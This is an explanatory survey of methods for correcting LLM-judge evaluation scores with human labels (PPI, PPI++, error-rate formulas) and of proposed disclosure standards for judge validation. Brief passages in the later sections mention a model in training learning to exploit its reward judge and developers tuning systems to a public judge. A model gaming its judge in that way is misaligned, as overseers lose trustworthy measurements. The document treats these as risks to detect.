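Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the researchers subtract the human average on that sample from the judge's average. They then subtract this difference from the judge's average on the remaining answers. Suppose the judge accepts 55% of 1,000 answers. On another 200, it accepts 53% and people accept 48%.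 The judge's rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample).

In the example, the judge's acceptance rate was 2 points higher on the remaining answers than on the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the rest. A λ of 1 adds the full 2 points, as in ordinary PPI, while a λ of 0 ignores the judge. Researchers pick the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets almost no weight.

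Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with the sensitivity and specificity formula. They prove that PPI is more precise in large samples when the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones being scored. For system A, with 200 human labels and 1,000 further verdicts, their variance formulas give these margins of error:

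| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 8.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| PPI | 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | 5.3 points |

The sensitivity and specificity formula can do worse than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though they could also be used to estimate the system's score directly. Lee and colleagues found that if a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for their correction to beat human labels alone, and more often still for systems with very high or very low scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

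The formula has an advantage when the human labels are for different answers from the ones being scored. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 scores a new system that gets 50% right, but the only human labels are for older answers, 75% of which were right. The judge also gives the older answers a score of 75%, because its two kinds of error cancel, so PPI makes no correction and leaves the new system at 60%. The formula returns 50%, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. A team that can label a random sample of each system's answers should therefore use PPI++, while a team with only old labels has to use the formula and assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

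On the biology questions, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 points instead of 4.8, and the 95% interval excluded the true value. The result was similar with a second judge. Chance may explain both results, because Fiedler calibrated the two judges on the same random third of the questions, and that sample may have favoured Gemma.

### How many human labels a judge can save

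PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that any such method has a limit, which depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. However many verdicts researchers collect, *n* human labels can give at most the precision of *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Using a judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ².

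They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it evaluates. Such a judge can't save more than half of the human labels. The limit usually applies when a new model is better than any available judge, unless judging an answer is easier than producing it.

For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones accurately. It rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.39, and the judge saves at most 39% of the labels despite agreeing with people 90% of the time. Agreement alone does not guarantee any savings, since a judge that accepts answers at random saves no labels, however often it agrees with people.

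Dorner and colleagues calculated how far a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed on two benchmarks. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the maximum reduction came close to half for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and in many cases it was much smaller. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the reduction slightly.

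The proof applies to unbiased methods that choose the labelled answers at random, and it doesn't rule out larger savings with more accurate judges. With PPI, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. A judge that is given a reference answer, as in ListQA, may well be that accurate.

### Choosing which answers to label

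Researchers can have humans label the answers most likely to improve the estimate, instead of labelling answers at random. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) give each answer a known chance of human review, which is higher where the outcome is harder to predict. They weight the results to compensate, so a reviewed answer with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times in the correction. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

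In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, using a pilot round to decide where to focus review gave only a small gain over simple random review. Random review had a variance 7.7% above the theoretical minimum. The pilot round reduced this excess to 1.8% with 500,000 tasks, but only to 7.6% with 20,000. Reviewers who check the results as they go face a more serious problem, since they may stop when the interval looks decisive. In 200 simulated runs with a check after every task, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Ameur and colleagues also give a wider interval that remains valid whenever the reviewers stop.

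For the sensitivity and specificity formula, Lee and colleagues recommend choosing how many correct and how many wrong answers to label. If the judge accepts most answers, errors in estimating its sensitivity matter more, so more of the labels should go to correct answers. But researchers don't know which answers are correct until someone has labelled them, so finding 50 wrong answers from a system that is right 90% of the time takes about 500 labels.

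In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) present a method for validating the judge before any correction, which estimates its correlation with people from a small number of labels. They had other language models score all the items, which is cheap, and calculated the judge's correlation with those models. They then drew 20 random subsets and had people label the subset where this correlation was closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 datasets, the estimates had 18.7% less error on average than with a randomly chosen subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to match random selection's accuracy. Judges often share mistakes, so agreement between models may be a poor guide on some tasks. The method also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

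If the aim is only to find the best system, the most useful labels are those that separate the candidates. A question that every system answered correctly doesn't show which is better. Choosing what to label on this basis is called active model selection, and *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) extends it to questions that arrive in a continuous stream.

Researchers also have to decide whether to label more items or collect several labels for each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about pairwise comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on new items. When there are several judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using the labels to calibrate the whole panel usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate judges.

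### What correction cannot repair

Correcting a score assumes that there is a single true score. There may not be one if raters can defend more than one label for the same item, as in the tasks that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls indeterminate. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are clearly helpful, 20% are clearly unhelpful, and the other 20% depend on what "helpful" means. The correct score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on the instructions to the annotators. More labels would narrow the interval around the score for whichever definition the annotators used, but they wouldn't settle which definition to use.

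A correction also reproduces any bias in the human labels. If a system gets 80% of its answers right, and annotators correctly label 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, they will mark 74% as correct, and a perfect correction of the judge's score will also give 74%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the judge's estimated error rates then describe its agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. Researchers who know the annotators' error rates can correct for those too, but only if the judge and the annotators make their mistakes independently. They would not be independent if, for example, both marked a wrong answer as correct because it was fluent.

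Finally, the calibration set may contain different kinds of answers than the test set does. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, in which GPT-4o's sensitivity as a judge was 0.88 on the shortest third of runs but 0.36 on the longest third, although length itself may not have caused the drop. An agent that needs more steps to succeed would therefore look worse than it is, and correcting its score with error rates measured on an agent that needs fewer steps would not fix this.

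Researchers can estimate the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose runs fell into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. They required at least five successful and five failed runs in a group before estimating the judge's error rates for it. With 600 labels, the groups that met this standard covered only 21% of the runs being scored, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80%.

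Without labels for some kinds of run, a score can honestly be reported only as a range. In another of their examples, a fifth of an agent's runs were of a kind the calibration set did not cover. Those runs could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the agent's score could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to the uncovered runs gave 43.1%, below that range. The true score was 52.5%. When people instead reviewed a random 12% of the new runs in the 48-group simulation, the average error was about 2 points.

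## What authors are being asked to disclose

Readers can correct a judged score only if they know the judge's error rates, and many papers leave out much more basic facts. In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, 40% of the studies did not give the judge's prompt. Several research groups have listed what authors should report. Some of the items help other researchers repeat a study, and others show whether its judge was right, which is a separate question because a study can be repeatable even if its judge is usually wrong.

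### The main proposals

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose the longest list, with 45 questions on five cards. (LLJ is their term for an LLM used as a judge.) The context card covers where people will use the results, the risks there, and the researchers' own backgrounds. The criteria card covers what the researchers want to measure, how they chose their definition, and whether anyone has validated it for this task. The prototyping card covers which models and prompts they tried and when they stopped adjusting them. The pipeline card records the final set-up, including the model's version, access date and settings, the full prompt, and how verdicts become scores. The evaluation card covers how the researchers checked the scores and what harm wrong results could do.

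The prototyping questions address a problem that shorter lists tend to miss, which is that the best score from many prompts can overstate a judge's accuracy. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 labelled answers, and the judge's true accuracy is 80% with each of them. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% by luck. Readers who see only the 87% can't tell that it is too high. The team can avoid the problem by testing the chosen prompt on new labelled answers.

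Only about five of the 45 questions ask directly for evidence that the verdicts are consistent or correct, so authors could complete most of the cards without comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. A form this long also encourages perfunctory answers. Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate the cards with three uses of judges (summarization, safety training and data labelling), but they do not test whether filling in the cards improves researchers' evaluations.

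Norman and colleagues propose a much shorter list, the five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. They ask authors to report kappa or a similar statistic alongside exact match, and to measure position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Authors should also run the judge at least three times at temperature zero with caching turned off, and test it on at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correct answers. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

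An unreliable judge could still pass. For example, a judge might pick whichever answer comes first on 10% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 10%. The first position wins half the time overall, so the measured bias is zero, even though the verdict depends on the order for 20% of pairs. Reporting how often verdicts change with the order, which Norman and colleagues also measured, would reveal this problem. A judge can also do well on two public benchmarks but badly on the task in the paper.

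In a protocol for leaderboards and papers that compare models, Ayyagari asks authors to run each judge at least five times and publish the scores from every run. Ayyagari also asks them to use a second judge from another model family, or state that their result holds only for the judge they name. Under the protocol, models ranked next to each other count as tied unless a test on the same prompts finds a difference between them. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap would find too many ties, because the two models' scores on the same prompts tend to rise and fall together.

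The lists by Rao and Callison-Burch and Yang and colleagues deal mainly with agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend eleven practices for reporting it, such as stating how they counted abstentions. Yang and colleagues include two questions about judges in a checklist for text-generation papers, asking whether the authors validated the judge against people and whether they kept human experts for criteria on which judges do badly.

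MedJUDGE, Li and colleagues' framework for healthcare, sets stricter requirements where mistakes could do more harm. The lowest of its three risk tiers covers research and teaching, the middle tier covers clinical support work that a person always checks, and the highest covers triage and medication alerts. Experts from one institution can validate a judge in the lowest tier, but the highest tier requires specialists from several institutions and a repeat of the validation at another site.

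For search research, Dietz and colleagues list more than a dozen ways LLM judges can mislead, and they suggest guardrails. The table compares the seven proposals. "Partly" means a proposal covers a related point or applies only in some cases.

| Item | LLJ Cards | Norman and colleagues | Ayyagari | Yang and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch | MedJUDGE | Dietz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
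| Model version and date | Yes | – | Version | – | – | Yes | Version |
| Full prompt | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly | Kept secret |
| Human agreement for each criterion | Partly | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Expertise of the human raters | Partly | – | – | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Ties and failed verdicts | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Repeat runs | Partly | At least 3 | At least 5 | – | – | Partly | Partly |
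| A second judge | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | Higher tiers | Yes |
| Correction for the judge's errors | – | – | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Individual verdicts released | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |

Six of the seven proposals call for a comparison with human labels, but no item appears in all seven. Someone who followed only Ayyagari's protocol would learn how stable a ranking is, but not whether people agree with it. Lee and colleagues recommend that authors correct their scores for the judge's errors, but none of the proposals requires this. Rao and Callison-Burch come closest by asking for a confusion matrix, which contains the counts needed for the correction.

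### What helps others repeat a study

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that some authors identify their judge only as "ChatGPT", without giving the version. Even the exact version may not be enough, because the settings matter too. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning for seven of their 21 judges, and they warn that the results could differ with it on. A team that cites Norman and colleagues' kappa for GPT-5.4 but leaves reasoning on is using a judge that the study did not test. Ayyagari therefore asks authors to report the reasoning budget along with the version and temperature.

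Authors can't control or describe everything about a commercial judge. Li and colleagues note that companies add their own hidden instructions to these models, so a paper that prints its full prompt may not show all of the model's input. Companies also retire models. The judged outputs and the judge's verdicts are therefore often more useful to later researchers than a description of the judge. Researchers can use them to recalculate agreement with ties counted differently, collect new human labels, or have a current model judge the same outputs.

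Some teams can't publish outputs for privacy reasons. Dietz and colleagues describe Valence, a company that offers AI coaching on problems at work and uses an LLM judge so that human reviewers don't have to see sensitive conversations. Valence checks its judge against human-labelled data. Such a company could publish the confusion matrix from this check without releasing any conversations.

If the judge and its prompt are public, developers can tune their systems to score well with it, so Dietz and colleagues advise the organizers of evaluation campaigns to keep both secret. After a one-off competition, the organizers can publish both with the results. The organizers of a permanent leaderboard have to choose between letting others check the judge and protecting it from gaming, unless they replace the judge regularly.

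Judging ten models five times each would cost $1,000 at the $20 per model that Arena-Hard's developers reported, and a second judge at the same price would double that. Ayyagari considers the cost of repeat runs negligible next to that of training a model, but he concedes that it is a burden when judging is the main expense, such as when a team compares many prompts. He also stopped one judge's run early to limit his spending.

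A small group should probably spend its money on more prompts and human labels before repeated judge runs. More prompts would have reduced the uncertainty in Ayyagari's rankings more than extra runs. Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about any single comparison. If an answer loses all five, the judge's true chance of preferring it could still be as high as about 45%. Repeated runs can't expose a mistake the judge makes every time, but human labels can. Those labels can be inexpensive, as Chiang and Lee's story ratings showed, though doctors or lawyers would charge far more than an English teacher.

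### What shows that the judge is right

Readers can't tell whether a judge is right unless the authors state what it is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues examined 183 mentions of automatic metrics such as BLEU in 50 papers. Authors stated which quality the metric measured in only 21% to 36% of the mentions, and did so for every metric in only 6% of the papers. An LLM judge's prompt usually names a quality, but readers can check it only if the authors publish the prompt.

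For each quality, Yang and colleagues then ask how well the judge agrees with people. If a public benchmark of human ratings covers the quality, they accept the judge's result on that benchmark instead of new labels. This makes validation cheaper, but the evidence is weaker because the result depends on whose ratings the benchmark contains, as Narayanan found with SummEval, and the benchmark's texts may come from much older systems. Even a few dozen human labels on the paper's own outputs would expose a large drop in agreement.

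Unreliable human labels are a good reason to report more about the labels, but they don't justify leaving a judge untested. If people can't agree on what a helpful answer is, a judge's score for helpfulness is also hard to interpret. Still, a common objection is that human labels are too unreliable to test a judge. Rao and Callison-Burch admit that their checklist assumes reliable labels, and that this is doubtful on the subjective tasks where judges are most common. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers the similar problem of indeterminate items.

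Li and colleagues ask authors to report how well experts agree with each other before reporting how well the judge agrees with them. Their review gives an example from MedHELM, a collection of medical tasks, where a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement). This would look poor without the clinicians' figure, which was only 0.43. Li and colleagues recommend adding experts until each new one changes the agreement by less than 0.05, rather than using a fixed number.

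Authors should also say whether the raters saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. People who see a model's answer first are more likely to agree with it, even when it is clearly wrong, according to experiments cited by Dietz and colleagues, who call this the rubber-stamp effect. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items, and raters who would otherwise label every item correctly accept half of its 20 mistakes. The measured agreement will be 90% rather than 80%. The LongDS-Bench team avoided the problem by hiding the verdicts. If people have to review verdicts directly, Dietz and colleagues suggest inserting some deliberately wrong ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

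Some proposals include pass marks, which are easy to enforce but hard to justify. MedJUDGE's lowest tier, for instance, allows a chain of judges an error rate of up to 30%. Li and colleagues base this limit on HealthBench, where physicians' agreement with each other had an F1 score of 0.73, and they treat the remaining 0.27 as the rate of disagreement. But F1 is not the share of cases on which physicians agree, so subtracting it from 1 does not give that rate. Li and colleagues call their limits provisional, and until someone tests them, authors should report the values they measured as well as whether the judge passed.

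### Reading a validation statement

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short validation statement that shows how to apply these items. The paper trains a language model using rewards from a judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which decides whether the model's answer satisfies each item on a grading list and which reasoning step is responsible. To check the judge, the researchers sampled ten answers at each of ten points in training, which gave 664 list items. Two of the paper's authors labelled these independently. The judge and the human labels agreed on whether an item was satisfied in 89.3% of cases (kappa 0.76).

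This is good evidence that the judge was usually right on the task for which the researchers used it, because they tested the same model that supplied the rewards, on answers from the actual training run. The two figures together also rule out a judge that always gave the more common label. They imply a chance agreement of about 55%. If the judge and the people accepted about equally many items, roughly two thirds of the labels were the same, and always giving that label would have matched people about 67% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B is also free to download, so others can still run it if its provider stops offering it.

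The judge disagreed with the human labels on about 71 items, but the figures don't show which way it erred. If it wrongly accepted most of them, training would have rewarded the model for work it had not done. A confusion matrix would show how many items the judge wrongly accepted and how many it wrongly rejected.

An overall agreement figure could also hide a decline during training. If a model learns to exploit its judge, the judge should wrongly accept more of its answers as training goes on. Agreement of 94% in the first half of training and 85% in the second would average close to the reported figure. The researchers sampled answers throughout training, so they have the data to check this.

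The uncertainty is larger than it would be for 664 independent items, because these items come from only 100 answers. The 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 points if the judge's errors on different items were independent, but it could be as large as 6 points if the judge tended to be right or wrong on a whole answer at once. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calculating such margins by resampling whole answers instead of single items.

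The human labels came from two authors who knew the method and had an interest in its success. The table of results doesn't show how often they agreed with each other, so readers can't tell whether 89.3% is close to the rate of agreement between humans. The paper also reports 80.7% agreement on which reasoning step was responsible, but only for items where both the judge and the human labelers named a specific step. If either often named none, the figure describes only part of the task. Rao and Callison-Burch want authors to report the share of items covered alongside the agreement rate.

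*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write professional research reports, tests whether its scores rank reports as experts would. Experts independently assessed 72 reports, one from each of six agents on 12 cases. The paper compares their assessments with the benchmark's scores on three dimensions. Kendall's tau averaged 0.70 to 0.75, so the scores ordered about 85% to 88% of pairs of reports as the experts did, ignoring ties. Simpler scoring methods agreed with the experts less closely.

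The researchers also explain that they counted the judge's "satisfied" label as a pass and its other two labels as fails. They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro from three candidate judges because it agreed best with the human-reviewed labels. Its measured agreement with those labels is therefore probably a little inflated, as in the example of the 20 prompts, though luck has less effect when there are only three judges to choose from.

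### What conferences require

In 2025, the main AI conferences had few rules about LLM judges. NeurIPS asked authors in its checklist to describe any language model that was an important, original or non-standard part of their core methods, so authors could reasonably leave out a judge they considered a standard evaluation tool. The ACL conferences' checklist covered the instructions given to human raters and the use of AI assistants in research, coding and writing. Neither checklist had a question about whether an LLM judge agreed with people. ICML required a statement about the work's impact on society, which did not cover evaluation methods.

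Adding a question to a checklist may do little to increase disclosure. ACL already asked authors, through its checklist, for the full text of their instructions to raters, but Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the language-processing papers they read included their evaluation guidelines. They did not study the checklist's effect, and some of those papers may have appeared at venues that don't use it.

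Compulsory sections seem to work better than checklist questions. De Wynter recorded a rise in limitations sections, but statistical tests became less common even though the checklist asked about error bars. Enforcement probably explains part of the difference. The ACL conferences can reject a paper without review if it has no limitations section, whereas authors may answer "no" to a checklist question.

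But de Wynter's figures show how many papers had a limitations section and don't measure the quality of those sections. If a section on judge validation were compulsory, authors could copy the same reassuring paragraph from one paper to the next. Requiring a specific result would make this harder. For example, a conference could ask for a confusion matrix comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of the paper's own outputs. Reviewers could see immediately whether the matrix was there, and authors could not honestly fill it in without doing the comparison.

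### Keeping up with new judges

Another objection is that judges improve too quickly for validation to keep up. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges over five weeks in the spring of 2026, and they describe the results as a snapshot. But researchers need to validate only the version of the judge that produced their results, because a better judge released the following month doesn't change how accurate those results are.

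Revalidation is mainly the job of people who reuse a judge or maintain a benchmark. They can't assume that a newer version is at least as good, since upgrades have often brought no measurable gain and have sometimes shifted scores sharply. Testing a new judge is cheap if earlier researchers released their outputs and human labels. Following Norman and colleagues' protocol on MT-Bench and JudgeBench takes about 16,400 verdicts (2,741 comparisons, each judged three times in each order). That would cost about $330 at the price Arena-Hard's developers reported, and other teams using the same judge and prompt could share the results.

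Published labels become less useful over time because companies may train new models on them, and a judge could then match the labels from memory. Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting fresh labels and having a trusted organization keep some test items hidden.

For judges in clinical use, Li and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers and repeating the full validation before adopting a new version. None of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed tested whether its judge's performance changed over time.
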